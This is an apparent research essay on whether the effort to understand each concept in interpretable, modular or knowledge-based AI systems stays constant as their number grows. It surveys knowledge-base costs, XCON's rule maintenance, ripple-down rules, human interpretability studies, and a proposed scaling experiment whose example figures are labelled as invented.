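Adding a named concept to Steerling-8B would mean labelling text for it and training the model further. Fenoglio and colleagues study networks that can take on new concepts. These networks use federated learning, in which several organisations train a shared network without exchanging their data. One hospital might have X-rays labelled for an enlarged heart, another might have X-rays labelled for fluid in the lungs, and a hospital that joins later might bring labels that none of the others have.

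Each concept has a module that estimates it from a shared summary of the input. For a new concept, the server adds a module and adds one more input to the part that makes the final prediction. In some versions, a concept can also depend on other concepts. If "shortness of breath" starts to depend on "bronchitis", only the module for shortness of breath has to change. Modules whose inputs stay the same keep their parameters when the network grows.

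Fenoglio and colleagues tested this on five standard sets of simulated data and two collections of chest X-rays. When new organisations joined, between 8% and 61% of the network's parameters changed, compared with 100% when starting again. Accuracy was close to that of training on all the data in one place for some datasets but not others. One design scored 80.7%, against 80.4% for training in one place, on the easiest simulated set, and 68.0% against 73.1% on one of the X-ray collections.

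These results only partly support the argument for constant cost. A new concept leaves most other modules' inputs unchanged, as in Parnas's preferred design, but 61% is a lot for an addition that is supposed to be local. The percentages are also for adding whole groups of concepts, so they don't give the marginal cost of adding one. All organisations also continue to train the shared summary. When it changes, the meaning of a module's estimate can change too, and someone may have to recheck old concepts even though their modules look the same.

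### One meaning per direction

Yang objects to making a whole model readable in this way. Yang argues that if every direction had to carry exactly one meaning, the number of concepts a layer can hold would grow only linearly with its width instead of exponentially, but does not prove or test this. Yang therefore wants named concepts at a few checkpoints and no restriction elsewhere.

The argument works if directions with one meaning each must be at right angles to one another, because a layer with 4,096 dimensions has room for only 4,096 such directions. Steerling-8B has about 33 concept directions per dimension, so they can't all be at right angles, although each has its own variable. Madsen and colleagues say that separate variables avoid superposition, but the model's concepts are still in superposition by the test of Elhage and colleagues.

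Naming a concept's direction makes it easier to find, but the direction can still interfere with others because they overlap. When the developers suppressed a concept about publishing by subtracting its direction, unrelated tokens such as "problem" and "breakpoints" became more likely. They fixed this by lowering only the scores of tokens that the concept promotes.

The exponential figure also overstates how many concepts a network would lose by keeping their directions fully separate, because it counts the concepts a layer can store, not those a network can compute. Adler and Shavit's limit for 4,096 neurons is roughly 2 million computed concepts, and fully separate directions would reduce that number by a factor of about 500. Keeping all of Steerling-8B's concept directions fully separate would require a layer 33 times as wide, and fully connecting two such layers would take more than 1,000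 times as many weights.

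## Cost records of knowledge bases and rule systems

Knowledge bases and rule systems store each statement or rule separately, so they have no overlapping directions that interfere with each other. If the cost per concept stays flat anywhere as the number of concepts grows, it should do so here. Some of these systems have records that go back decades, but most of the records measure the cost of writing a statement, which can be very different from the cost of understanding it.

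### The price of a statement

A knowledge base usually consists of triples, each with a subject, a property and a value, such as (Lewisham, "instance of", London borough). Heiko Paulheim's *How much is a Triple?* (2018) estimates the cost of producing one.

| Knowledge base | How people built it | Cost per statement |
|---|---|---|
| Cyc | Paid experts wrote it by hand | $5.71 |
| Freebase | Volunteers wrote much of it | $2.25 |
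| NELL | A program read web pages, with some human correction | 14.25 cents |
| DBpedia | Programs converted Wikipedia's fact boxes | 1.85 cents |
| YAGO | Programs combined Wikipedia with a dictionary database | 0.83 cents |

For Cyc, Paulheim divided a total cost of $120 million by 21 million statements. Freebase had no payroll, so he based his estimate on the time Wikipedia's editors spend on a sentence, about 19 minutes, valued at the US minimum wage. For DBpedia and YAGO, he estimated the programmers' time from the amount of code.

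Each handwritten statement takes new labour, while the cost of an extraction program is fixed and shared by hundreds of millions of statements. DBpedia is also cheap because Wikipedia's volunteers had already written the facts, and the estimate doesn't include their time. All five figures are average costs of writing a statement. They don't measure the time a reader needs to understand one, which is the same few seconds for "Lewisham is a London borough" whether the statement cost six dollars or one cent to write.

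Even for writing, the averages don't show how the time per rule changed with the size of the knowledge base. *Public Knowledge Graphs* (2025), a set of lecture slides from the University of Mannheim, gives the plan and the outcome for Cyc, which Douglas Lenat started in 1984. The plan was 250,000 rules in 350 person-years, or 2.8 hours per rule. By 2017, the project had taken about 1,000 person-years and held 21 million axioms and rules, which is just under six minutes each. The thirtyfold difference is not good evidence that writing a rule became faster, because the first figure was a forecast and many of the 21 million statements are probably much simpler than the rules Lenat had in mind.

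Language models have since made knowledge bases far cheaper to write. In 2025, Yujia Hu, Simon Razniewski and colleagues released GPTKB v1.5, a knowledge base of 100 million triples. They asked OpenAI's GPT-4.1 for facts about one thing, then for facts about the things named in its answers, and so on. The project cost $14,000, or 0.014 cents per triple, less than a hundredth of Paulheim's figure for DBpedia. GPTKB also puts some of a neural network's knowledge into modular form. A reader can look up what GPT-4.1 answered about Lewisham, but not how the network stores that fact or uses it elsewhere.

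Some of those answers are wrong, so somebody has to check them. In *Efficient Knowledge Graph Accuracy Evaluation* (2019), Junyang Gao, Xian Li and colleagues modelled the checking time as 45 seconds to identify a triple's subject, plus 25 seconds for each fact about it. With ten facts per subject, that is about 30 seconds per fact, or 6 cents at the minimum wage. Checking a triple by hand therefore costs more than 400 times as much as generating it, and checking all 100 million would take about 410 person-years. The formula doesn't contain N, so the cost per triple doesn't grow with N, but this is an untested assumption of the model.

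An auditor can estimate the share of correct triples to within 5 percentage points, with 95% confidence, by checking about 385 random triples, whether the knowledge base holds a million triples or a billion. The work per triple therefore falls as the knowledge base grows, but the auditor still doesn't know which of the unchecked triples are wrong.

### Digital's 6,200 rules

Rule systems are a harder test of the premise that each concept has a bounded number of neighbours, because rules that act on the same data can affect each other, while most triples don't.

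The best-known case is XCON, originally called R1. Digital Equipment Corporation let customers combine the parts of its VAX computers so freely that most of the systems it sold were one of a kind. From January 1980, Digital used the program to complete each order and work out where its 90 or so components should go. John McDermott, its main developer, describes in *The Formative Years* how his group at Carnegie Mellon University built it from if-then rules. For example, one rule makes the program check the panel space before it puts a certain module for connecting terminals into a cabinet with enough free slots.

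| Date | Rules | What had happened |
|---|---|---|
| April 1979 | 250 | Prototype finished after three person-months |
| September 1979 | 750 | Experts had pointed out mistakes in its output |
| June 1980 | 500 | Developers had rewritten the program |
| December 1980 | 850 | It had several new abilities |
| 1982 | 2,000 | It covered more types of computer |
| November 1983 | 3,300 | It covered every system Digital sold in volume |
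| 1987 | 6,200 | Digital was writing a successor |

The counts up to 1980 come from McDermott. Those for 1982 and 1983 come from kube-dojo's *The Rule-Based Fortune*, an unsigned online history that takes them from a 1984 retrospective by two of the developers. The last count comes from Soloway, Bachant and Jensen's *Assessing the Maintainability of XCON-in-RIME* (1987).

Adding rules took little work at first. The prototype grew by about 83 rules per person-month. In 1980, the developers needed less than one person-month to add about 50 rules that configure an incomplete order twice, once with the missing parts and once without. They also added about 100 rules for customers with special requirements. When a requirement matters, these rules adjust the data, and the program then continues as before. Neither addition required much change to the existing rules, so D was close to zero for the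 person writing a new rule.

Each addition took little work, but McDermott found that adding knowledge piece by piece had made the program convoluted and harder for its maintainers to understand. When he and three colleagues rewrote it, they removed about 150 of the 750 rules by cutting redundancy, merging special cases and simplifying the strategy. Better ways of handling data and goals made another 150 unnecessary. The rewrite took four person-months, longer than the prototype had taken, and McDermott expected the program to need at least one more rewrite.

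The rules also depended on each other in ways that their text didn't show. When two rules apply and one has all the other's conditions plus more, the program uses the more specific one. A new rule can therefore override an old one whose text hasn't changed, so someone reading the old rule has to know which others might override it. McDermott limited this by grouping the rules into loosely connected subtasks. If every pair of rules had needed to be considered, the number of pairs would have grown about 53-fold as the program went from 850 rules to 6,200.

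According to Soloway and colleagues, by 1987 the system still performed satisfactorily but was getting harder to change. About half the rules changed every year, or roughly 12 each working day. Little can be inferred about dependencies from that rate alone, because 40% to 50% of Digital's product knowledge also changed every year, so even a parts catalogue with independent entries would have needed constant revision.

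The growing difficulty of each change is better evidence. Yen, Juang and MacGregor (1991), in *Using Polymorphism to Improve Expert Systems Maintainability*, call the maintenance a nightmare. They say one major cause was that nobody had properly specified each rule's function, which made the rules hard to understand and modify. This fits the argument for linear cost, but also fits much slower growth.

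Digital responded with a new rule language called RIME, short for "R1's Implicit Made Explicit". Developers using it assign each rule to a particular problem and to a step in solving it, such as proposing an action or ruling one out. Bachant (1988), in *RIME*, calls it as much a programming methodology as a language. XCON's developers ran the program every day without understanding its task well enough to design a tool for collecting its rules.

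XCON shows that storing knowledge in separate pieces isn't enough to keep the cost of understanding one piece constant. It is weaker evidence against the argument for constant cost, because that argument requires the connections between pieces to be few and stated. XCON's original rules left many connections unstated, and RIME was an attempt to state them.

### An hour per order

Before Digital put XCON into service, six experts checked its output on 50 orders. They spent eight hours on the first order, two on the second and about one on each of the others. Most of the initial time evidently went into learning how to check such output, which they had to do only once. They found 12 mistakes, all easy to fix. People at Digital expected the program to configure at least 90% of orders correctly soon.

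From May to December 1980, however, the factories filed problem reports on about 40% of orders. Roughly a fifth of the reports described no real problem, and about two fifths came from wrong or missing rules. McDermott concluded that the program had met only a tiny fraction of the possible orders during the test. Checking typical output consistently took an hour per order, but it revealed little about the rare special situations, which had needed twice as many rules as the basic task.

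### Exceptions instead of edits

Another family of rule systems, ripple-down rules, stayed easy to extend for much longer. In the 1980s, pathologists and engineers at the Garvan Institute in Sydney developed them after growing frustrated with maintaining a program that added clinical comments to laboratory reports. *Two decades of Ripple Down Rules research* (Richards, 2009) explains the method with a guessing game about animals.

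Suppose a system has a rule that any animal that croaks is a frog, and it misclassifies a toad, which also croaks. An expert leaves the frog rule as it is and attaches an exception to it. To write the exception, the expert compares the toad with the stored frog that led to the original rule and picks a feature that tells them apart, such as short back legs. The exception applies only where the frog rule would have applied, so the expert doesn't have to consider animals that don't croak, such as leopards. A computer can recheck all the stored cases after each change, which takes more computation as the system grows but no more of the expert's time.

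*Experience with long-term knowledge acquisition*, by Compton, Peters and colleagues, examines several years of activity logs from Pacific Knowledge Systems, which sells ripple-down rule systems. Experts kept adding knowledge for years, and could add it very quickly whatever the size or age of the knowledge base. According to UNSW's *Ripple Down Rules*, one pathology laboratory built more than 16,000 rules, over two and a half times as many as XCON had in 1987. This is the strongest evidence for constant cost, although it comes from a company with an interest in the result.

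This is still a record of writing rules rather than understanding them. With exceptions added, the frog rule means that croaking animals are frogs unless an exception applies, and exceptions can have exceptions of their own. Someone who reads only the general rule misses these, just as someone who labels a sparse autoencoder's feature "London borough" can miss that it never activates for Lewisham. Understanding a single conclusion is easier, because the reader only has to follow the path of rules that led to it. For a panther in Richards's example, the path is "doesn't croak, has black spots, is black". The length of such paths grows roughly with the logarithm of N if the tree of rules is well balanced, but can grow in proportion to N if the rules form a long chain.

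Adding a new kind of conclusion can also require overriding older rules, because the simplest version of the method allows only one conclusion per case. In Richards's example, five rules name an animal. Adding whether it is a mammal or an amphibian would take five more rules to override them, for a total of ten. A version that allows several conclusions per case needs eight.

### Five statements about films

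An ontology is a knowledge base with definitions precise enough for software to draw conclusions from them. To explain a conclusion, the software can produce a justification, a set of statements that is enough to prove it and from which nothing can be removed. Matthew Horridge, Samantha Bail and colleagues studied how hard these are for people to follow in *The Cognitive Complexity of OWL Justifications* (2011). One of their examples comes from an ontology about films, which implies that no person can exist. The justification has five statements:

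- No person is a film.
- Every R-rated thing is a "category film".
- Every category film is a film.
- A thing is R-rated exactly if it has a thriller script or if all its violence levels are high.
- Anything that has a violence level is a film.

The fourth statement causes the problem. If a thing has no violence level, then all its violence levels are high, because it has none that aren't. That makes it R-rated, and so a film. Anything with a violence level is also a film, by the last statement. Everything is therefore a film, and since no person is a film, the statements imply that there are no people.

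Here the reader has only five statements to consider, but even people experienced with ontologies can find the conclusion baffling. Horridge and colleagues scored justifications for difficulty, adding points for features such as a mix of statement types or a condition that covers everything without appearing to. They then tested the scores by asking students to judge whether sets of statements implied a conclusion. The scores predicted the students' errors fairly well, with some exceptions.

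Unlike the prices of triples, this score measures understanding. It depends on the justification and the conclusion, not on the size of the ontology, which supports the idea that a reader can ignore most of a modular system. But the score also suggests that *b*, the time per neighbour, varies a great deal, since five statements that interact badly can take longer to understand than fifty in a simple chain.

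One conclusion can also have many justifications. Suppose a conclusion takes ten steps to derive, and the ontology contains two interchangeable statements for each step. Those 20 statements give 2¹⁰ = 1,024 justifications of ten statements each. Reading one justification is enough to learn why the conclusion holds, but removing the conclusion means breaking all of them. If someone reads the justifications one by one and deletes a statement from the first, 512 others still prove the conclusion.

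### The work left to people

These systems are easier to understand partly because they do less. Middlesex University's *Configuration with R1/XCon (1978)* reports that by 1986 XCON had processed 80,000 orders with 95% to 98% accuracy and was saving Digital an estimated $25 million a year. But it only configured computers. Even extending it from VAX machines to Digital's PDP-11 line was a challenge, because the PDP-11 line had more than ten times as many components and more ambiguous constraints.

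Bobrow, Mittal and Stefik (1986) point out in *Expert Systems* that systems of this kind concentrate on a single task and often don't represent the limits of their own knowledge. A person could read and understand every rule and still not know for which orders the rules would fail. Finding that out is part of checking, and it can take a lot of work.

People who use a knowledge base also do some of the work that a neural network does itself. A language model can read a complaint about parking in Catford and use the fact that Catford is in Lewisham to suggest which council to write to. With Wikidata, a person has to recognise that Catford is a place, look it up, follow the link and decide what to do with the answer. Understanding the Wikidata entry doesn't require explaining those skills, but a full account of the same concept in a language model would have to explain them. If the entry takes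 less work to understand, some of the difference comes from modularity and some from the missing abilities, and we can't tell from these records how much comes from each.

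## Experiments with human readers

Records of knowledge bases mostly show how long people take to write a statement. Interpretability researchers have also tested how well people understand part of a network when they look at it or at an explanation of it. None of these experiments increased the number of concepts in a system while keeping everything else the same, but they do test whether larger networks are harder to read, whether single neurons are the easiest thing to read, and whether modules help.

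### Pointing at a feature

Colin, Goetschalckx and colleagues (2026), in *Capability ≠ Interpretability*, compared six image models. Two were supervised models, which learn from labelled images, and four were foundation models, which developers train on broad data and then adapt to many tasks. The researchers trained a sparse autoencoder on each model and analysed about 13,400 responses from 377 people.

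For each feature, participants saw nine photographs that strongly activate it, heatmaps showing where it is active in each photograph, and a synthetic image designed to activate it. In one experiment, they clicked on the part of a new photograph where they expected the feature to be active. A score of 50 is chance level. In the other experiment, they described the feature in their own words, and the researchers measured how similar different people's descriptions were.

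| Model | Type | Clicking score | Agreement between descriptions | Confidence (1–5) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ViT-B | Supervised | 86.0 | 0.52 | 3.61 |
| ViT-S (smaller) | Supervised | 80.3 | 0.49 | 3.43 |
| CLIP | Foundation | 79.7 | 0.44 | 3.51 |
| DINOv3 | Foundation | 79.6 | 0.46 | 3.41 |
| SigLIP | Foundation | 71.4 | 0.44 | 3.38 |
| DINOv2 | Foundation | 71.0 | 0.43 | 3.68 |

All four foundation models scored below ViT-B, the supervised model of the same size. They probably hold more concepts in a layer of the same width, so their lower scores fit the claim that crowding makes concepts harder to understand. However, nobody counted the concepts, and all five models had dictionaries of the same size (7,680 entries). The scores also closely followed how concentrated a feature's activity is in one part of the image. DINOv3, whose training encourages such local features, did much better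 than DINOv2.

Among the six models in Colin and colleagues' study, those better at classifying images or dividing them into regions tended to be harder to read. The correlations between performance and interpretability on these tasks ranged from −0.48 to −0.77, but none was statistically significant. Colin and colleagues conclude that interpretability is unrelated to performance, but six models are too few to establish that.

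*Does human-alignment benefit interpretability?* reports that a version of DINOv2 trained to match people's similarity judgements was significantly easier to interpret than the original.

### Nine models of different sizes

An earlier and larger study is Zimmermann, Klein and Brendel's *Scale Alone Does not Improve Mechanistic Interpretability in Vision Models* (2023). It covers 767 units, mostly single neurons or channels, in nine models. The models have 6.8 million to 89 million parameters and were trained on 1 million to 400 million images. More than 1,900 people gave over 130,000 responses, of which 76,000 passed the quality checks.

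Participants saw nine images that activate a unit strongly and nine that activate it weakly. They then picked which of two new images activates it strongly, so guessing would be right half the time. With real photographs as examples, people were right about 80% of the time for every model. None of the newer models had units that were easier to interpret than those of GoogLeNet, the oldest and smallest. If larger models hold more concepts, the difficulty of recognising what a unit responds to hardly changed with the number of concepts.

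The task was easy, though, because the two new images came from the extremes of the unit's activations. When Zimmermann and colleagues used slightly less extreme images in two of the models, accuracy fell sharply, and it fell almost to chance when the examples were synthetic images. People had learned what the images that activate the unit most strongly have in common, which is only part of what the unit does.

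Participants could also find the answer by elimination. In *Capability ≠ Interpretability*, Colin and colleagues repeated the task for two of the nine models but replaced the strongly activating examples with images that give almost no information about the unit. Participants should then have scored 50%, but they scored 60.0% for ResNet-50 and 53.6% for ViT-B/32, presumably because the weakly activating examples showed what the unit does not respond to. In the original study, ResNet-50 had looked slightly easier to read, with a score of 83% against 80% for ViT-B/32. But ResNet-50's score is 23 points above its new baseline and ViT-B/32's is more than 26 points above its own, which reverses the order. Differences of a few points in the 2023 study are therefore little evidence that one model is easier to read than another.

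### A direction can be easier to read than a neuron

In *Choosing the right basis for interpretability*, Colin, Goetschalckx and colleagues (2024) used a similar task to compare single neurons with directions that combine many neurons. They recruited 481 people and tested two older image classifiers, ResNet50 and VGG16. For each of 80 neurons per model, they took the 300 images that activate it most and learned a dictionary of ten directions from the whole layer's activations on those images. They then tested the direction that was most often the strongest.

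| Experiment | Single neurons | Dictionary directions |
|---|---|---|
| ResNet50 | 78.8% | 83.5% |
| ResNet50, similar subjects in both sets of examples | 76.2% | 85.1% |
| VGG16, similar subjects in both sets of examples | 77.1% | 81.5% |

The last two experiments made elimination harder. If the strongly activating examples showed monkeys, for instance, the researchers looked for weakly activating examples that also showed monkeys or related animals. The directions still had an advantage, and it was larger in deeper layers.

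These results are evidence against equating "local" with "easy to understand". A neuron is the most local part of a network, but in a network with superposition it may respond to several unrelated things. Readers did better with a pattern spread over many neurons because it was more likely to stand for one thing. ResNet50's directions were spread over more neurons than VGG16's, which suggests more superposition, but they were easier to read. When people judged single neurons, the two models did not differ significantly.

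A truly local code could still be very easy to read. In Thorpe's example, every neuron has exactly one meaning, so nobody would need a dictionary. A good dictionary gives readers much the same thing, an entry for each concept, but making it takes a fixed amount of work. The participants did none of that work, since they saw only the finished sets of images.

Studies of other systems also found that the choice of directions matters. Templeton and colleagues found that random features from their dictionaries were easier to interpret than random neurons in Claude 3 Sonnet. *Neuron-Based Explanations of Neural Networks Sacrifice Completeness and Interpretability*, which includes a user study, reports that in AlexNet, an early image classifier, the directions along which activations vary most are easier to interpret than neurons. But spreading a concept over many units doesn't help by itself.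 *From superposition to sparse codes* (2025) describes a 2012 experiment by Murphy and colleagues on lists of numbers that represent words. In a test of interpretability, people achieved 46% precision when most of the numbers were nonzero and 92% with a sparse version.

### Checking labels for rare concepts

Matching pictures tests whether people can see a pattern, but not whether a written label is correct. *Rethinking Crowd-Sourced Evaluation of Neuron Explanations* (Oikarinen, Yan and colleagues, 2025) checked labels by asking online workers which images contain the labelled concept and comparing their answers with the neuron's activations. Checking one label on all 50,000 images in the collection, with three workers per image, would cost about $600.

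The researchers reduced the price of checking a label to 72 cents by using another AI model to estimate which images contain the concept. They used these estimates to choose 90 informative images. Two workers judged each image, and a formula combined their answers with the model's estimate. Checking 1,000 labels this way cost $720. The price per label doesn't depend on the number of labels, but it rises if a label combines several concepts, since workers have to look for each of them.

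Rare concepts are a problem because workers make mistakes. In a small test, they were wrong about 13% of the time. If a concept appeared in 50 of the 50,000 images, a worker with that error rate would find about 44 of them and wrongly mark about 6,500 others. So if a larger system has more rare concepts, checking them on random images takes more work per concept, just as finding them in random text does. Choosing which images to show avoids much of this extra work. Choosing them with a second model that already recognises the concept works best, but choosing them by the neuron's activations alone was also much better than choosing at random.

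### Modules and true beliefs

Hardly anyone has directly tested whether people understand a modular network better than a non-modular one. *Explainable Neural Computation via Stack Neural Module Networks* (Hu, Andreas and colleagues, 2018) did, using two networks that answer questions about pictures of simple objects. Both networks work in steps, and at each step a reader can see which words and parts of the picture the network is focusing on. In the modular network, a reader can also see which of nine modules it is using, such as `Find` or `Compare`.

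People first rated how clearly they understood the steps. In a separate test, they predicted whether the network's answer would be right, without seeing the answer. Half of the answers were right, so guessing would score 50%.

| Network | Clarity (1–4) | Correct predictions by people | Network's own accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Modular, trained on experts' sequences of modules | 3.47 | 54.5% ± 6.9 | 96.5% |
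| Modular, trained without them | 3.33 | 62.5% ± 6.7 | 93.0% |
| Not modular | 2.46 | 56.5% ± 6.9 | 98.9% |

People clearly found the modular network easier to follow, but whether it gave them more accurate beliefs is much less certain. Their predictions were reliably better than chance only for the version trained without experts' sequences, and even that version's margin of error overlaps with the non-modular network's. The margins imply about 200 judgements per network, too few to establish a difference of six points.

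The version that people found clearest also led to the worst predictions. Hu and colleagues suspect that it had learned to imitate the experts' sequences without solving the questions that way. If so, a reader would see sensible steps that don't explain the answer. The number of modules was fixed, so the experiment doesn't show how either network's readability changes with N.

Ratings of clarity or confidence were misleading in other studies too. DINOv2 had the highest confidence ratings of the six image models but the lowest clicking score. In *The Impact of Concept Explanations and Interventions on Human-Machine Collaboration* (2025), people who saw no explanations gave the system 0.74 out of 1 on a questionnaire about how well it helped them understand, and some groups that saw concepts rated it no higher.

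### How many concepts one explanation can contain

*Overlooked Factors in Concept-based Explanations* (Ramaswamy, Kim and colleagues, 2022) varied the number of concepts people had to consider. The study asked 125 online workers about a model that classifies scenes. An explanation gave each of four possible scenes a score by adding or subtracting points for the objects in the picture. For example, a bed added 4.2 points to "bedroom" and a coffee table subtracted 1.5. Participants ticked the objects they could see, then chose the scene they thought the model had predicted. One group saw example photographs of each scene instead of scores.

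| | 8 concepts | 16 concepts | 32 concepts | Examples only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Median time per image | 17.4 s | 27.5 s | 46.2 s | 11.6 s |
| Share of the concepts present that people recognised | 71.7% | 61.0% | 56.8% | – |
| Correct predictions of the model's choice | 64.8% | 63.2% | 63.6% | 60.0% |

The times fit the formula *a* + *bD* well, where *D* is the number of concepts in the explanation. With *a* = 7.8 seconds and *b* = 1.2 seconds, the formula gives 27.0 seconds for 16 concepts, and people took 27.5. Each further concept therefore added about the same amount of time, but people recognised a smaller share of them. They might have needed more time per concept to recognise them equally well. Some of the additional concepts may also have been harder to see.

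The extra time didn't help people predict the model. They were right about 64% of the time regardless of the number of concepts, compared with 25% for guessing. They were right almost as often when they had only examples.

Participants also chose the explanation length they preferred, after seeing how often explanations of each length agree with the model. Of the five options, 28% chose 8 concepts, 33% chose 16 and 21% chose 32. Only 6% chose 64. Ramaswamy and colleagues therefore recommend an upper limit of 32, whereas some existing methods use more than a thousand concepts. This limit is based on what participants preferred. Nobody did the recognition task with 64 concepts, so the study doesn't show whether understanding breaks down above 32. Most participants knew little about machine learning, and the researchers think that developers fixing a model might accept longer explanations.

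### Short explanations of large systems

A limit on the length of an explanation doesn't limit the number of concepts in a system. If software selects eight relevant concepts, someone who reads at the speed of these participants needs about 17 seconds, whether the system holds a hundred concepts or a million. N does affect how much work the software does to select them.

Researchers already rely on explanations that include only some of the concepts. *ConSim* (2025), which uses language models in place of human readers, describes sets of up to 500 concepts but shows only those above a threshold of importance. In *Concept-Based Abductive and Contrastive Explanations for Behaviors of Vision Models* (2026), for every behaviour tested, most explanations contain eight concepts or fewer.

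A short explanation stops working if a decision depends on many small influences. Suppose the second most important concept contributes half as much as the most important one, the third a third as much, and so on. The top 32 concepts then account for 54% of the total in a system with 1,000 concepts, but only 28% in a system with a million. To cover the same share, an explanation has to list more concepts as the system grows. If contributions fall with the square of the rank instead, the top 32 account for 98% in both systems. Steerling-8B uses up to 160 concepts for each prediction, so its explanations could exceed the limit readers prefer unless a few concepts dominate.

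Researchers can look for this problem by adding concepts to an explanation and measuring how well it matches the model. *Measuring the (Un)Faithfulness of Concept-Based Explanations* (2025) tested several methods that find concepts automatically this way. Two improved steadily and then levelled off, which suggests a natural length for the explanation. Others barely improved or got worse, so a longer explanation doesn't necessarily make up for a poor method.

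A short explanation can also depend on the images used to produce it. Ramaswamy and colleagues found that, for the same model, the main concepts behind "hockey arena" were a grandstand, a goal, an ice rink and a scoreboard when they used one collection of images, but a plaything and a road when they used another. Such an explanation is quick to read but may not apply to other images.

Total reading time also depends on the number of explanations. Someone who wants to know why a model made one decision may need only one explanation, but an auditor who wants to understand a million concepts needs at least a million. At 17.4 seconds each, reading them would take about 4,800 hours, or nearly two and a half working years. The time per concept stays flat only if no explanation needs more than eight concepts. If the auditor also has to check how each concept interacts with all the others, the time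 per concept grows with the number of concepts, however short the explanations are.

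## An experiment that would separate the claims

A direct test has to vary N, which the scaling study by Madsen and colleagues did not. Nobody knows N for an ordinary language model, so the test needs networks trained on an invented world in which the experimenter sets N.

### Data and networks

Suppose the training data are short descriptions of made-up towns. Each description mentions k = 10 properties out of N, such as "has a port" or "is on a railway", and each property can be worded in several ways. The network has to predict further facts about the town, which are determined by rules that the researchers drew at random. One rule might be that a town with a port and a railway has a blue town hall unless it also has a market. The properties have ordinary names, so a reader can label them, but nobody can guess the rules from the names.

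N is 100, 1,000, 10,000 or 100,000. Each property shares rules with exactly four others, so D = 4 at every N, and most rules link properties in the same group of 20. The researchers also set how often each property appears, and they must adjust for cases where one property requires another. For example, if "has a container port" should appear in 1% of descriptions and "has a port" appears in 10%, the generator must add a container port to one in ten of the towns with ports. *SynthSAEBench* (Chanin and Garriga-Alonso, 2026) includes a correction of this kind in its generator of artificial activations.

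The researchers then train three kinds of network to the same loss: dense, weight-sparse (with nearly all weights at zero) and explicitly modular, with a separate part for each group of 20 properties. They train five networks of each kind at each size, 60 in total.

The training method in *InterpBench* (Gupta, Arcuschin and colleagues, 2024) can help keep the modular networks modular. It uses interchange interventions, which replace some of a network's activations on one input with its activations on another. Training rewards the network when a swap changes its output as the same swap would change a known program's output. It also penalises any change in output after a swap in a part that should be irrelevant. The main networks in *InterpBench* passed both kinds of check every time.

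### Explaining one concept

The researchers draw 40 properties from each network. For each property, an AI agent starts afresh with some descriptions that have the property and some that don't, but it isn't told the property's name. The agent has to find where the network represents the property, name it, and explain how it combines with others. *Automated Interpretability and Feature Discovery in Language Models with Agents* (Marin-Llobet and Ferrando, 2026) describes a suitable method, in which an agent proposes competing explanations and tests them with targeted prompts.

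A second agent, which sees only the explanation, then predicts the results of 100 new interventions at the place the explanation names. The researchers choose cases so that the output changes in half of them, and the explanation fails if they can't find enough such cases. The explanation passes if at least 90 predictions are correct. One that is right only 80% of the time would pass about 0.6% of the tests. After a failure, the first agent keeps working and faces 100 different interventions next time.

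The researchers record the hours, tokens and computation used for each property, and separately record the fixed amounts used to train tools. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso train a dictionary of 4,096 entries in 15 to 20 minutes on one graphics chip. If computation grows with the square of the dictionary's size, as Templeton and colleagues reasoned, 100,000 entries would take 150 to 200 hours.

The closest existing record of costs is in *Can Language Model Agents be Helpful Circuit Explainers in Mechanistic Interpretability?* (Khan, Kohli and colleagues, 2026). Their agents explained 84 small circuits for an average of $0.40 to $1.76 each, depending on the model used. At the higher price, the 2,400 explanations in this test would cost about $4,200, though explaining large networks would probably cost more. If people needed a day for each explanation, as the researchers who traced circuits in weight-sparse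 models did, they would take nearly ten working years. It would be more practical for people to repeat 120 of the explanations, which would take about half a year and show whether their hours grow at the same rate as the agents' tokens.

Some explanations will never pass, so the experiment needs a limit. Khan and colleagues stopped after three hypotheses per component and left some components unresolved. Here, researchers could stop after 100 hours on each property and record any unfinished one as "at least 100 hours". Excluding unfinished properties would remove the hardest ones and make the time needed per property seem to grow more slowly with the number of concepts than it does.

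### What each argument predicts

The researchers fit the formula

cost per concept = A × N^β,

where A is a constant. If β is 0, the cost doesn't change with N. If β is 1, it rises tenfold whenever N does. The marginal cost is 1 + β times the cost per concept, so it grows at the same rate.

| Argument | Prediction | What would refute it |
|---|---|---|
| Constant cost, for modular networks | β between −0.2 and 0.2 | A 95% range for β entirely above 0.2 |
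| Linear cost, for dense networks | β near 1 | A 95% range entirely below 0.8 |
| Exponential cost, for networks nobody has separated into concepts | No single β fits, because growth keeps getting steeper | Agents explaining most properties at N = 100 without tools for finding features |

The researchers should set these limits before they start. Over the full range of N, a β of 0.2 means a fourfold increase, and a β of 0.8 means a 250-fold increase. A β between these values would support neither the constant nor the linear argument.

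Even linear growth gives a β slightly below 1. With the earlier figures of one hour for a concept alone and 36 seconds for each other concept, the fitted β is 0.91, because the first hour is still about half the total at N = 100. Logarithmic growth, as in Simon's watch, gives a β of about 0.13, so it would count as flat in this test.

Testing the exponential argument requires additional networks with 5 to 20 properties. A reader who had to check every pattern would check about 100 per concept at N = 10 and 52,000 at N = 20.

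The shape of the dense networks' curve matters as well as its slope. Networks 2,048 neurons wide can't avoid superposition once N exceeds 2,048. If superposition is what makes concepts hard to understand, the cost should start to rise faster around that point.

### An example with invented figures

Suppose the agents' typical times, in minutes per property, are as follows. All the figures are invented.

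| Network | N = 100 | 1,000 | 10,000 | 100,000 | β | 95% range, five networks per size | 95% range, one network per size |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Modular | 10 | 11 | 12 | 12 | 0.03 | −0.09 to 0.15 | −0.24 to 0.30 |
| Weight-sparse | 12 | 20 | 29 | 50 | 0.20 | 0.08 to 0.32 | −0.07 to 0.47 |
| Dense | 20 | 55 | 220 | 900 | 0.56 | 0.44 to 0.68 | 0.29 to 0.83 |

The ranges assume that retraining a network typically changes its average time by a factor of two, and that properties within a network typically differ from its average by a factor of three.

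With five networks per size, the modular result is flat and the dense result rises, so the common claim would be right about the direction. The dense result rises more slowly than the linear argument predicts, so that argument would be wrong about the rate. The weight-sparse result is undecided because its range includes increases from 1.7-fold to ninefold.

With one network per size, we could conclude very little from the same times. The time needed to understand one property could stay flat or rise eightfold in modular networks, and it could still grow linearly in dense ones. Drawing 1,000 properties from each network instead of 40 would reduce the margin of error only from 0.27 to 0.26, because all the properties in a network share the random effects of one training run. Reducing it to about 0.06 would take 20 networks per size.

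Differences between training runs have already made sparse autoencoder designs hard to compare. Chanin (2026), in *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?*, compared four similar designs, each trained three times. On several standard measures, a different design scored best in each set of runs.

### Confounders and controls

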